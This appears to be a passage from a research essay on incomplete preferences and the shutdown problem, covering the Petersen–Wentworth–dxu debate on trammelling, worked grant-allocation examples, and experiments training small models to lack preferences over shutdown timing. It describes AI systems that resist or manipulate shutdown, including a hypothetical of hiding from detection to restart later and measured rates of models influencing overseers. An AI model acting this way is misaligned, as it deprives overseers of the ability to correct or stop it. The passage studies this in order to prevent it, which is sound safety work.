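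Petersen answered that picking a plan doesn't give the agent complete preferences, even at the start. Suppose the agent must choose from H, H+ and S, and picks S. If it preferred S to H+, it would pick S every time it faced these options, but next time it might pick H+. It isn't indifferent between S and H+ either, because then it would prefer S to H, which it doesn't.

People sometimes do behave as Wentworth describes. *Choices without preferences* (2025) applies a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences to several well-known behavioural anomalies, including "coherent arbitrariness", in which someone's first valuation of a good is arbitrary but later valuations stay consistent with it. DSM doesn't require this consistency. A naive agent reconsiders at every node, and under DSM it may switch to any plan that was acceptable at the start and is still available. After swapping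 H for S, the AI may accept an offer to swap back. Wentworth's description of an agent that locks in a plan fits a resolute agent better.

But DSM doesn't forbid the AI from defending its plan either. Suppose an operator is about to replace S with H, and the AI can prevent this only by accepting S−, a worse version of S. It has a gap between S− and H, so DSM permits it to accept S−. Petersen agreed that having several permissible options is not enough to make an AI safe to shut down, and that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to determine how the agent picks among them.

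Petersen cares about permissibility because of a principle in that proposal called Timestep Near-Dominance. It roughly requires that an AI not mind moving probability between futures in which shutdown comes at different times. If several such futures are permissible, the AI has no reason to prefer one distribution of probability over them to another, and so no reason to interfere with shifts between them. But if only one were permissible, the AI would object to anything that made the others more likely.

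Wentworth and Petersen disagree partly about the word "trammelling". Both accept that the AI picks a plan, and whether we call that trammelling doesn't affect what the AI does next. Petersen's theorems don't show whether it will then resist interference.

### Whether gaps show up in behaviour

Wentworth later suggested that he and Petersen had been talking about two different sets of preferences. Petersen starts with the preferences a designer gives the agent, then adds a choice rule. Wentworth had been thinking about revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from the agent's choices. The two sets might differ, and Wentworth wanted to know whether a DSM agent's revealed preferences would still be incomplete.

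Wentworth argued that the behaviour we want around shutdown implies a revealed gap. The AI should not spend resources to cause or prevent the button being pressed, but it should spend them to get better outcomes both in futures where the button is pressed and in futures where it isn't. In the grants case, the AI would never pay to switch between H and S or between H+ and S, but it would pay to turn H into H+. The sweetening test implies that no agent that simply maximizes expected utility can behave this way, which Wentworth saw as a new way of explaining why the shutdown problem is hard.

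Petersen largely agreed, reasoning from Thornley's theorems. According to them, an agent that has complete preferences and certain other properties needed for usefulness will not be shutdownable. So if we observe an agent that is both useful and shutdownable, its preferences must be incomplete.

Petersen also warned against reading too much into a few choices. An agent that picks H over S might prefer H, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between them. When outcomes are uncertain, its choice also depends on its beliefs, so an observer has to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same choice. Observations can show that a gap exists or that it doesn't, but Petersen thinks limited evidence usually leaves the question open.

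Gaps in an agent's preferences may be hard to detect, even for a careful observer. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, compare what we can learn from choice data with and without assuming that preferences are complete. Without that assumption, checking whether someone's choices fit a consistent set of preferences becomes computationally hard and may require infinite data. They offer tools for cases where an analyst sees only some of the choices a person would make from each set of options, and apply them to three existing experiments.

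For a DSM agent in a tree without chance events, a single run cannot prove that a gap exists, because the agent reaches an undominated result and some completion of its preferences always ranks that result at least as high as every other result it could have reached. A developer can get better evidence by restarting the AI from the same state. If the AI picks S over H+ in one run and H over S+ in another, no single complete ranking fits both choices, because the first implies that S is at least as good as H+ and the second that H is at least as good as S+.

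So preference gaps can persist in the AI's behaviour, at least across repeated runs. Wentworth also requires that the AI reliably refuse switches that involve giving something up. This is harder to meet, because DSM permits the AI either to refuse or to accept them. Petersen acknowledged not having worked out how DSM combines with the other principles in Thornley's proposal.

### Reaching H+ through S

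A commenter called dxu argued that gaps fail to restrain an AI for a more basic reason. In dxu's example, an agent must choose between A and B, which it can't rank. If it picks B, it can trade B for A+. This has the same structure as the sweetening tree, and an agent that foresees the second offer has to pick B.

An AI that follows DSM moves between classes of outcomes when this leads to something better, whereas the hope behind incomplete preferences, as dxu described it, is that an agent will improve its situation within one class and never act to move itself into another. The AI would still move if taking H+ lowered its final score by half a point on each theory, because it would end up with (10.5, 10.5), which it prefers to H.

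For shutdown, dxu imagined an AI that goes inactive for a while to avoid detection, after arranging to restart under better conditions. An agent that refuses to pass through shutdown on the way to a better state misses a sure gain, and dxu expected a capable agent to notice this and modify itself to stop missing such gains. An agent that accepts the temporary shutdown behaves just as a committee of cooperating subagents would.

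Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end with either A+ or B and requires neither, so the agent still has no reason to make one more likely than the other. But dxu pointed out that the first choice is mandatory, because the prospect of A+ makes the agent reliably pick B over A.

Both descriptions are correct. Petersen compares final results, and the gap between H and S as final results remains. If the partner withdrew the later offer of H+, the AI would again be free to pick either. dxu compares the steps along the way, where DSM can require the AI to accept a grant that it doesn't prefer to the one it holds. This is harmless in a grant-maker, which ought to accept S if it leads to a better health grant, but it matters a great deal if the step is causing or preventing a shutdown.

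dxu then considered an agent that uses its starting point to break ties. If it begins with A, it trades its way to A+, and if it begins with B, it stays there. Such an agent moves towards the best outcome in whichever class it started in. An AI that began with its shutdown button unpressed would therefore work towards the best future in which the button stays unpressed, and might stop people from pressing it. DSM does not require this tie-breaking rule, but it doesn't exclude the rule either.

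The two also disagreed about whether an agent with gaps in its preferences must behave like subagents striking a deal. Wentworth imagined one subagent that favours futures in which the button is pressed and another that favours futures in which it is not. He feared they might agree that the AI should cause a shutdown when this is especially good for the first and prevent one when this is especially good for the second. He suspected that a single agent with the same preferences would commit to the same policy, though he had not worked through the mathematics.

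Petersen asked for an example in which an agent strictly prefers such a commitment to what it would have done under DSM, and argued that there can't be one, because DSM already excludes every plan that the agent disprefers to another. dxu thought this missed the point, arguing that DSM agents can't improve on their plans precisely because they already make the trades that subagents would make. Petersen answered that a negotiated deal would settle how often each side gets its way, but the bounded results always leave some options X and Y for which the agent may choose X every time, choose Y every time, or alternate between them.

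Petersen's answer shows that DSM does not impose a particular deal, but not that the agent avoids deals altogether, since DSM requires some trades across gaps whenever refusing them would leave the agent with a dominated result. Petersen conceded that for an agent built out of subagents, collusion between them would be the major initial obstacle to giving it lasting gaps.

### Whether a complete agent could make the same choices

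In a later exchange, another commenter asked for a decision tree in which an agent with gaps acts in a way that no agent with complete preferences could. Petersen first gave an example with two separate choices. From H, H+ and S, the AI might pick H+ or S, but not H. From H+, S and S+, it might pick H+ or S+, but not S. An agent indifferent between H+ and S would match the AI in the first choice. But it would prefer S+ to H+, so it would always pick S+ in the second, whereas the AI might pick H+.

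Petersen then combined two choices in one tree. Suppose the AI first picks H or S+, then picks H+ or S, and funds both of the grants it chose. Adding up their scores gives:

| Grants funded | Total scores | Permitted by DSM? | Complete agents that would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and H+ | (21, 21) | Yes | Those with a sentientist weight of up to 0.10 |
| S+ and H+ | (11, 121) | Yes | Those with a weight from 0.10 to about 0.124 |
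| S+ and S | (0, 210) | Yes | Those with a weight of about 0.124 or more |
| H and S | (10, 110) | No, because S+ and H+ is better on both theories | None with a positive weight |

An observer who assumed that the AI was indifferent between H and S+ would infer that it preferred H to S, and so H+ to S. The observer would then wrongly predict that the AI could never fund both animal grants. More generally, no single weight makes all three permitted results equally good, so any complete agent with a fixed weight would rule out at least one of them.

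The commenter accepted that gaps help to predict what an agent might do, but wanted to use them to design agents that behave more safely than complete ones. Petersen had acknowledged that we can always find several ways to rationalise a decision after the fact. If every series of choices is one that some complete agent could have made, the commenter asked, why not build that agent?

This is right about any single series of choices. Each permitted result in the table is the best available for some agent with complete preferences. A designer could draw a weight at random before the first choice of each run and have the AI maximize with that weight from then on. Over many runs, the AI could produce all three results, as an agent with gaps in its preferences might.

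The two designs differ when someone offers to change the result. A complete agent with a weight of 0.05 values H and H+ together at 22.05, and S+ and S together at 10.5, so it would give up some of the value of its health grants to stop anyone from replacing them with the animal grants. An AI with a gap between the two pairs has no such reason to resist, though DSM alone would still allow it to.

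## How repeated allocations produce a fixed exchange rate

When Petersen combined two picks in one decision tree, DSM ruled out one of the four possible results. It rules out results on a larger scale whenever the results of many grants add up, because an AI that compares totals can rank many plans that differ only in choices it could not rank one at a time. As the series of grants gets longer, DSM permits a smaller share of the possible plans, and the AI's choices look increasingly like those of an agent with a fixed exchange rate between people and animals. The worked examples below are illustrations, not published results, although some rely on well-known theorems.

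### Ten grants and eleven plans

Suppose the AI knows in advance that it will make a series of grants. In each round it can buy either 10 units of benefit for people or 10*r* units for animals, where *r* is above 1 and varies between rounds. Pairs such as (20, 100) now show the total benefits to people and to animals, in that order. The human-centred view counts only the first number, and the sentientist view counts the sum of both. If *r* were below 1, both views would favour people and the AI would have no preferential gap.

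With three rounds, at *r* = 2, 5 and 10, the AI has eight possible plans. The last column shows how many animal units the AI would seem to treat as worth one human unit.

| Choices at *r* = 2, 5, 10 | Total | Dominated? | Exchange rate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, people, people | (30, 0) | No | Above 10 |
| People, people, animals | (20, 100) | No | 5 to 10 |
| People, animals, people | (20, 50) | Yes, by (20, 100) | None |
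| Animals, people, people | (20, 20) | Yes, by (20, 100) | None |
| People, animals, animals | (10, 150) | No | 2 to 5 |
| Animals, people, animals | (10, 120) | Yes, by (10, 150) | None |
| Animals, animals, people | (10, 70) | Yes, by (10, 150) | None |
| Animals, animals, animals | (0, 170) | No | Below 2 |

Each of the four undominated plans has a cut-off value of *r*, and helps animals in every round where *r* is above it and people in every round where *r* is below it.

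This holds for any number of rounds. Suppose a plan helps people in a round with a high *r* and animals in a round with a lower *r*. If the AI swaps those two choices, people still get 10 units and animals get more, so the original plan is dominated. Only plans with a cut-off avoid being dominated this way.

No other plan dominates a cut-off plan. A rival that helps people in the same number of rounds does less for animals. One that helps people in fewer rounds scores lower on the human-centred view. One that helps people in more rounds scores lower on the sentientist view, because each extra round for people gains 10 units and loses more than 10 for animals.

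With *N* rounds there are *N* + 1 places to put the cut-off, so *N* + 1 of the 2*ᴺ* possible plans are undominated, and DSM permits exactly these. That is 11 of 1,024 plans for ten rounds and 21 of about a million for twenty.

The AI's preferences do not determine which cut-off it should use. The eleven plans for ten rounds range from ten grants for people to ten grants for animals, and the AI has a preference gap between any two of them. By Petersen's definition no trammelling has occurred, because all eleven were permissible at the start and the other 1,013 possible plans never were. Yet whichever of the eleven the AI follows, an observer could explain all ten choices with one exchange rate. Wentworth's complaint that DSM moves the trammelling to the start describes this case well.

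A bounded gap leaves the AI fewer plans to choose from. For example, if *r* takes each whole-number value from 2 to 11, an AI that admits only exchange rates between 4.5 and 8.5 can choose among five of the eleven cut-offs.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, reaches a similar conclusion about a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Unless Robert's purchases fit a single price per life, he could save more lives by spending the same money differently. If he cares separately about 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds, then either his purchases fit some relative value for the two groups, or he could save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

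Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. He may consider it taboo to price a life and adjust his purchases until he sees no way to save anyone else. If he ends up funding everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, his choices are consistent with any price in between. An AI could reach a cut-off in the same way, by swapping grants until no swap helps, without considering how much an animal matters.

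### Grants of unequal size

The swap works neatly because every grant to people is the same size. Suppose instead that the first round offers 10 units for people or 30 for animals, and the second offers 1 unit for people or 2 for animals. Then *r* is 3 in the first round and 2 in the second.

| Plan | Total | Cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| People, then people | (11, 0) | Yes |
| People, then animals | (10, 2) | No |
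| Animals, then people | (1, 30) | Yes |
| Animals, then animals | (0, 32) | Yes |

The second plan helps animals only in the round where they gain less for each unit people give up. None of the other plans dominates it, but no exchange rate makes it the best plan, because it is better than (11, 0) only if a human unit is worth less than 2 animal units, and better than (1, 30) only if a human unit is worth more than about 3.1 animal units.

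The plan fails once the AI can randomize. A 90% chance of (11, 0) and a 10% chance of (1, 30) gives an average of (10, 3), which does as much for people and more for animals.

A graph shows why this happens in general. Each plan is a point, with human benefit on the horizontal axis and animal benefit on the vertical axis. By randomizing between two plans, the AI can reach any average on the straight line that joins them, so the available averages fill a solid shape. An undominated point must lie on the upper-right edge of that shape. Every such point has a supporting line, which is a straight line that passes through the point and touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of this line is an exchange rate at which no available plan is worth more than the one the line touches.

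In the example, the edge from (11, 0) to (1, 30) has a slope of 3 animal units per human unit. The 90:10 mixture lies partway along this edge, so only an exchange rate of 3 fits it. The plan at (1, 30) is at a corner, so any rate from 2 to 3 fits it.

*A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post restating a result by Stuart Armstrong, extends this to any number of values. If an agent can mix its policies, every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of those values, with no negative weights. The post's examples of values one person might hold include the total welfare of everyone and the total welfare of all mammals, and it suggests applying the theorem to conflicting moral theories.

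The proof is essentially that of the complete class theorem, with values in place of possible states and weights in place of probabilities. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) therefore treats the theorem as a link between individual and group decisions. Thornley objected to using the theorem against preference gaps because it assumes complete preferences. This objection has less force here, since each moral theory ranks every total by its own score. The only gap is between the theories, and the theorem does not assume that the AI has filled it.

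The geometric argument assumes that the AI ranks gambles by their average score on each theory. An AI that accepts Lederman's Negative Dominance principle can reject the argument. This AI prefers neither (11, 0) nor (1, 30) to (10, 2), so it need not prefer a gamble between the first two to (10, 2). The swapping argument for equal grants is more secure because it compares only guaranteed results.

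Refusing to randomize gives the AI little extra freedom when individual grants are small. An undominated plan may do less for animals than the point on the edge of the shape that does equally well for people, but the shortfall is always less than the animal benefit available in a single round. Over hundreds of small grants, that difference hardly matters. Yudkowsky has a similar caveat for large purchases. Robert might pay up to $500,000 per life elsewhere but pass up a chance to save 100,000 lives for $200 million, or $2,000 each, because he has only $100 million.

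Tolerating small losses doesn't help much either, at least once an agent has a single utility function. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a group's utility function nearly respects its members' unanimous preferences, it differs from a weighted sum of their utilities by at most half the size of the violation allowed.

Even if the AI's choices fit a fixed exchange rate, it may have reached them without consulting one. In a comment on abramdemski's post, jessicata points out that a weighted sum can fit any undominated outcome, even one chosen by another method. Her example is Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. It always gives an undominated result, but the weights that fit the result depend on which options were available.

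Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* raised the same objection, that a procedure might need different weights for different sets of options. One reply was that an agent usually has some idea of which sets of options it will face, so it can treat its whole policy as a single choice. Either one set of weights then fits that policy, or another policy does better on every value. The objector answered that an agent with different expectations would need different weights, so the procedure still differs from maximizing one fixed sum. Both points are correct. Someone predicting how the AI would handle a new series of grants should not rely on the rate that fitted the last one, but if the rate does change between series, the AI may be wasting money.

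### Budgets that start afresh each year

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) finds this kind of waste in funders that give each cause a fixed annual budget, a simple version of how Open Philanthropy divided its money between worldviews. Sempere infers relative values from a funder's decisions. If the funder chooses 10 units of one cause over 2 of another, and 3 units of the second over 5 of the first, then a unit of the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the second. Opportunities differ the next year, so the same budgets may imply a range that does not overlap with this one.

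Suppose a funder makes two equal grants a year, one for people and one for animals. In the first year, *r* is 2 for one grant and 4 for the other. In the second year, it is 10 and 20.

| Policy | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant each, every year | People at 2, animals at 4 | People at 10, animals at 20 | (20, 240) |
| Swap between years | People at 2 and 4 | Animals at 10 and 20 | (20, 300) |

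Each year's decisions are undominated on their own. The first year's decisions imply an exchange rate between 2 and 4, and the second year's imply a rate between 10 and 20. By swapping between years, the funder could do 60 more units of good for animals without doing less good for people.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments on Sempere's post that worldviews don't cause the problem, since a funder with only one would also have it if it had to spend the same amount every year. His solution is to allow saving and borrowing across years within each worldview's budget. In the example, the human budget would pay for both grants in the first year and the animal budget for both in the second, which gives (20, 300) without anyone having to say what an animal is worth.

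But Ngo's solution creates a cut-off. Over the two years, the funder helps people when *r* is 4 or less and animals when *r* is 10 or more, so any exchange rate from 4 to 10 fits its choices. That range depends on how the funder initially divided its budget. If the animal budget had been three times as large as the human one, the best plan would have been (10, 340), which fits a rate between 2 and 4.

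Sempere calls such rates "dangling" because they depend on arbitrary facts, such as how stubbornly each side negotiates. He suggests that a funder would do better to ask itself how much it values each cause. Ngo sees dangling rates as principled, since utility functions have no common unit, and thinks that if someone asked him how much he values each cause, he would do something close to dividing resources between worldviews internally. Michael St. Jules adds that Sempere assumes there is one coherent set of values to discover, which ignores most of the problem of moral uncertainty.

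Ngo and St. Jules are right that an AI with a preference gap between the two theories may find no exchange rate through introspection. Sempere's argument still holds, because even without knowing which rate is correct, the funder in the example can see that using two rates is worse than using one.

Sempere also objects that a fixed animal budget could imply that a salmon is worth 0.01% of a human in one year and 10% in another. If every animal except one koala died, the whole animal budget would go to the koala. St. Jules replies that this happens only if budgets are assigned to causes rather than worldviews. People also matter under a sentientist worldview, so its share would go to them once animals became a poor use of money. This puts a lower limit on the exchange rate, as the condition that *r* is above 1 does in the examples here, but a wide range of rates above that limit remains possible.

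There are practical reasons not to make every swap. Ngo warns that one worldview's causes might look more urgent each year, so its budget would keep borrowing on a promise to repay once the urgency passes. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other worldviews in case that one is badly wrong. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, notes that animal charities could hardly function if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. The benefits of grants in different years then can't simply be added together, so the swap may not be an improvement. Sempere accepts the point and suggests rebalancing every few years.

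### Offers that arrive without warning

A funder that doesn't know what offers it will get next year cannot plan its swaps. Suppose the AI never expects another offer, so each one surprises it. Suppose also that it follows Global-DSM, which means it never chooses a total worse than one it passed over if it can still avoid doing so.

The AI first chooses animals at *r* = 3 and is then offered a choice at *r* = 5. If it chose people, its total would be (10, 30), although it could have had (10, 50) by choosing people first and animals second. It must therefore choose animals again. At *r* = 2 it could choose either, because (10, 30) and (0, 50) are both undominated. Choosing people has the opposite effect, committing the AI to people at every lower *r* and leaving it free at every higher one.

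The AI is therefore free to choose either people or animals only when *r* is between the highest value at which it has chosen people and the lowest value at which it has chosen animals. Suppose *r* is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 101 in each offer, and the AI tosses a fair coin whenever it is free to choose either. After *n* rounds, the range in which it is free averages 1/(*n* + 1) of the original range.

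The *n* past offers cut the original range into *n* + 1 pieces, and the undecided range is always one of them. Which one depends on the coin tosses and the order in which higher and lower offers arrived, both of which are independent of the pieces' lengths. The pieces average 1/(*n* + 1) of the original range, so the undecided range does too.

| Rounds completed | Average share still undecided | Average number of free choices so far |
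|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 99 | 1% | 5.2 |

The last column is the sum of each offer's chance of falling in the undecided range, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. Over about a hundred rounds, the AI's preference gap therefore affects only about five choices, and its earlier choices settle the rest. A biased coin would change where the undecided range ends up, but not its average length.

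The order of the offers can matter more than anything else. Suppose the AI gets ten surprise offers, starting at *r* = 2 and doubling each time up to 1,024. If they arrive in rising order, the AI tosses its coin until it first chooses animals. Every later offer is higher, so all the remaining grants go to animals. If the offers arrive in falling order, all the grants after the AI's first choice of people go to people.

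| Order of the ten offers | Average grants to people | Average grants to animals |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | About 1 | About 9 |
| Falling | About 9 | About 1 |

The AI has the same preferences, the same coin and the same ten offers in both cases. The order doesn't matter under either moral theory.

In the long run, unexpected offers may favour animals, because *r* has a lower limit of 1 but no upper limit. However often the AI has chosen people, it can still choose animals when offered a higher *r* than any before. A single choice for animals at *r* = 3, made by coin toss, commits it to animals at every higher rate, including a thousand or a million. An AI that could not say whether large numbers of animals outweigh people may therefore act as though they always do, because of one early grant.

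An AI that expects offers without knowing their terms can avoid this dependence on order by choosing a policy in advance. Suppose it will get two offers, each with a value of *r* equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 101. If it plans to help animals above *r* = 26 in the first round and above *r* = 76 in the second, its average total is (10, 697.5). With a cut-off of 51 in both rounds, the average is (10, 760). If the AI ranks gambles by unanimous expected score, it should reject the first policy. It must then pick a single cut-off for all rounds before seeing any offers, but its preferences still don't determine which one.

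Petersen's Proposition 9 guarantees that some choices remain free despite surprises, but only when outcomes fall into separate classes, which totals like these do not. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates such classes with outcomes that each have a label *s* and a quantity *c*. The agent can compare two outcomes only if their labels match.

This picture fits shutdown, where the label could be the AI's shutdown time. But benefits to people and to animals are quantities, and an option can have more of both. In the three-round table, the AI prefers both (20, 100) and (10, 150) to (10, 70), but it cannot rank the first two against each other. Proposition 9 therefore gives no lower limit on how far the undecided range can shrink.

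### What keeps the gap open

An AI that forgot its earlier grants would be free in every round but would waste a lot. Suppose *r* takes each value from 2 to 11 over ten rounds and the AI tosses a coin every time. Its average total is (50, 325), whereas a plan with a cut-off could give (50, 450) for certain. The coin tosses produce one of the eleven undominated plans only about 1% of the time. Sempere makes a similar criticism of a "sortition" model of moral uncertainty, in which an agent with 20% confidence in a theory follows it in a random 20% of cases. An AI could avoid the waste by using its coin once, to pick a cut-off for the whole series.

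Separate agents can also keep their gaps. If ten AI systems make one grant each, none passes over a total that it could have reached alone. Their combined total may still be dominated, just as Yan's two players could reach a result that both like less than another available one. Some people accept this for the sake of safety. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *the train to crazy town*, contrasts dividing resources among subagents that represent different worldviews with maximizing a single overall value, which may suit ideal agents but seems too risky for others. The developer of an AI that runs as thousands of copies partly decides whether they count as one agent or many, but the people and animals who miss out lose the same amount either way.

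A moral theory can also give the AI a reason not to treat its grants as one plan. The swapping argument works only if 10 units of benefit to one group can replace 10 units to another. A human-centred view based on what the AI owes to each person can rule this out, just as it can rule out the contract to fill gaps.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument allows for this, since Robert can care about any number of categories of people as long as he trades them off consistently. If each group of people is its own category, no swap improves matters for all of them. All 1,024 plans for ten rounds are then undominated, and the AI keeps its gap in every round. But it also has a gap between helping one person and helping a hundred others, which most human-centred views would not accept.

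An AI could instead limit how far back its plan reaches. If it starts afresh every ten rounds, it has about 29 free choices in a hundred rounds instead of about five. Its exchange rate may then differ from one block of ten to the next, and the AI will miss the gains from swapping grants between blocks, as Sempere's funder does between years.

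## Whether gaps would last in trained and self-modifying AI systems

A long series of grants can make an AI act on a fixed exchange rate while leaving its preferences unchanged. But the preferences could change too, and a gap might close in four ways. Training might reward the AI for trading off people against animals at a steady rate. The AI might settle the question itself while reflecting on its values. It might have no reason to object when someone else settles it. Or someone might build a successor with a single utility function because that is simpler.

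Most of the experiments concern training, and they come from work on shutdown, not on animals.

### Why ordinary training leaves few gaps

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Researchers often model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI always knows what state it is in and every action in every state earns a definite reward. Such a process always has a best policy without random choices. Thornley counts an AI as lacking a preference only if it chooses at random, so an AI that learns such a policy has complete preferences by this definition.

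Whether a gap lasts depends partly on how a gap is defined. An AI that always funds animals when its two theories disagree never randomizes, but it might still have a gap and be following a tie-breaking habit. Ordinary rewards do not favor keeping the gap, though, because an AI that preferred the animal grants would earn just as much.

Human feedback can hide gaps before training starts. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which is better, and use the replies to fit a reward model that gives every answer a number. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people must pick an answer even when they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI learning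 from these choices will model the person as boundedly rational, much like someone who has a settled ranking but makes mistakes.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot always has reason to defer to a fully rational human. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what the human wants. They conclude that AI systems should not assume that human preferences are complete. This is an argument for AI that can represent gaps in other people's preferences. An AI that tried to satisfy those people would then have to act on incomplete preferences too, but the argument doesn't show that it would keep them.

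For shutdown itself, they propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority instead of relying on a gap. No amount of success at a task could then outweigh the instruction. Such a ranking violates the continuity axiom but can still be complete. A grant-maker that gave the human-centred score this kind of priority, and used the sentientist score only to break ties, would always prefer H to S.

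### Training a gap on purpose

Thornley's method for producing a gap is to have the AI repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. The AI gets less reward for repeating a type of choice it has already made often. Without memory it can't alternate between types, so the best it can do is choose at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on very simple agents, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They wanted the agents to have the gap from Thornley's shutdown proposal, with no preference about how long they run before shutdown but ordinary preferences between futures of the same length.

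Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for a coin of value *c* was

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current attempt, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect at the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent is on its third attempt. It earns 1.11 times the basic reward *c*/*m* for a length it has never chosen, the basic reward for one it has chosen once, and 0.9 times the basic reward for one it has chosen twice. The team proved that any policy that maximizes this reward over a series of attempts chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

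In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids based on new designs. A June 2026 version of the paper adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small by current standards.

In the table below, randomness runs from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses as if by a fair coin toss. Usefulness is the share of the available coins or points that the agent gets, given the length it chose.

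| System | Randomness without gap training | Randomness with it | Usefulness without gap training | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

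Random choice alone could mean indifference. An earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, comes close to a sweetening test. Each of 1,000 prompts offered a smaller coin without the delay button or a larger one with it, with values that varied across prompts. An indifferent model would have started to prefer the larger coin once the difference in value changed. The trained model took the larger coin 436 times and the smaller one 564 times, and its choice on the average prompt was close to 50–50. But when it pressed the button and the larger coin was available, it never took the smaller one. Its behaviour therefore fits a gap between lengths combined with ordinary preferences within each length.

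### Whether the trained gap does its job

The gap is meant to stop an AI from giving something up to avoid shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested this by letting the small Llama model influence a human overseer to make a later shutdown likely. Influencing the overseer raised the expected number of coins but lowered the number for each possible shutdown time. The model did it 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after gap training.

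That result is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to choose randomly between any two options would also score about 50%. The experiments in the June version address this problem. The researchers trained the larger models on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo, then tested them on 500 prompts of a different kind. In one, a model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft scoring 9. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, which raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the draft's score by one point whether shutdown comes early or late.

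| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts where influencing was the likelier choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

Coin tossing can't explain these changes, because Qwen's probability fell below 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. But both probabilities stayed well above the zero that the theory predicts.

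Three sets of control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown improved the work at every length, Qwen favoured it, as an agent with the intended preferences should. When influencing shutdown required no sacrifice, Qwen was close to indifferent. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases, even when this meant doing worse work. It may have learned something closer to a rule against influencing the shutdown time than a lack of preference about it.

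### Why a moral gap is harder to train

A developer can easily measure how long an AI ran before shutting down, and every run has exactly one length. Thornley expects this to make the gap easier to train than full agreement with human values. Grants are harder to classify, since one grant may help both people and animals. A developer could still reward an AI for varying its choices between pure health grants and pure animal grants, but would have to decide how to treat mixed grants.

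The developer would also have to rescale the rewards. Dividing each coin by *m* makes the best result at each length worth the same. In the 2025 journal version of the first study, when one length offered a coin worth 1, the randomness measure stayed above 0.5 without rescaling as long as the other length's coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. Rescaling could therefore be rough, but it would still be needed because sentientist scores can exceed human-centred ones by much more than a factor of ten.

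A deeper difference appears when the AI leaves training. Thornley argues that a competent AI never considers any shutdown time strictly impossible, so all its real choices are between gambles that give every length some chance. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Choice | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
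| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer would resist shutdown. Thornley's AI allows it, because that gives the AI more paperclips at each length and it doesn't care how likely each length is. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the AI ranks all such gambles by adding up their expected utilities at each length and, as intended, ignoring the lengths' probabilities. So although its preferences have a gap in training, they are complete over every choice it will face in deployment.

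The same disregard for probability would be hard to defend in a grant-maker. Suppose the AI ignored how likely its choice was to produce a health grant instead of an animal grant. It would prefer a 1% chance of H+ and a 99% chance of S to a 99% chance of H and a 1% chance of S, because H+ is better than H. That choice would lower the expected human-centred score from 9.9 to 0.11, which no one who took the human-centred view seriously could accept.

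Thornley's complete ranking also needs a scale for comparing improvements at different lengths. To set it, developers would train the AI to be indifferent between two gambles. For grants, these would be a coin toss between H+ and S, and another between H and S+. Their expected scores are (5.5, 55.5) and (5, 60), so the unanimity ranking leaves a gap between them. Training the AI to be indifferent here would give it an exchange rate between improvements to health grants and improvements to animal grants. A pluralist who thinks the two theories share no scale would have to reject that step.

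### What it costs to keep a gap

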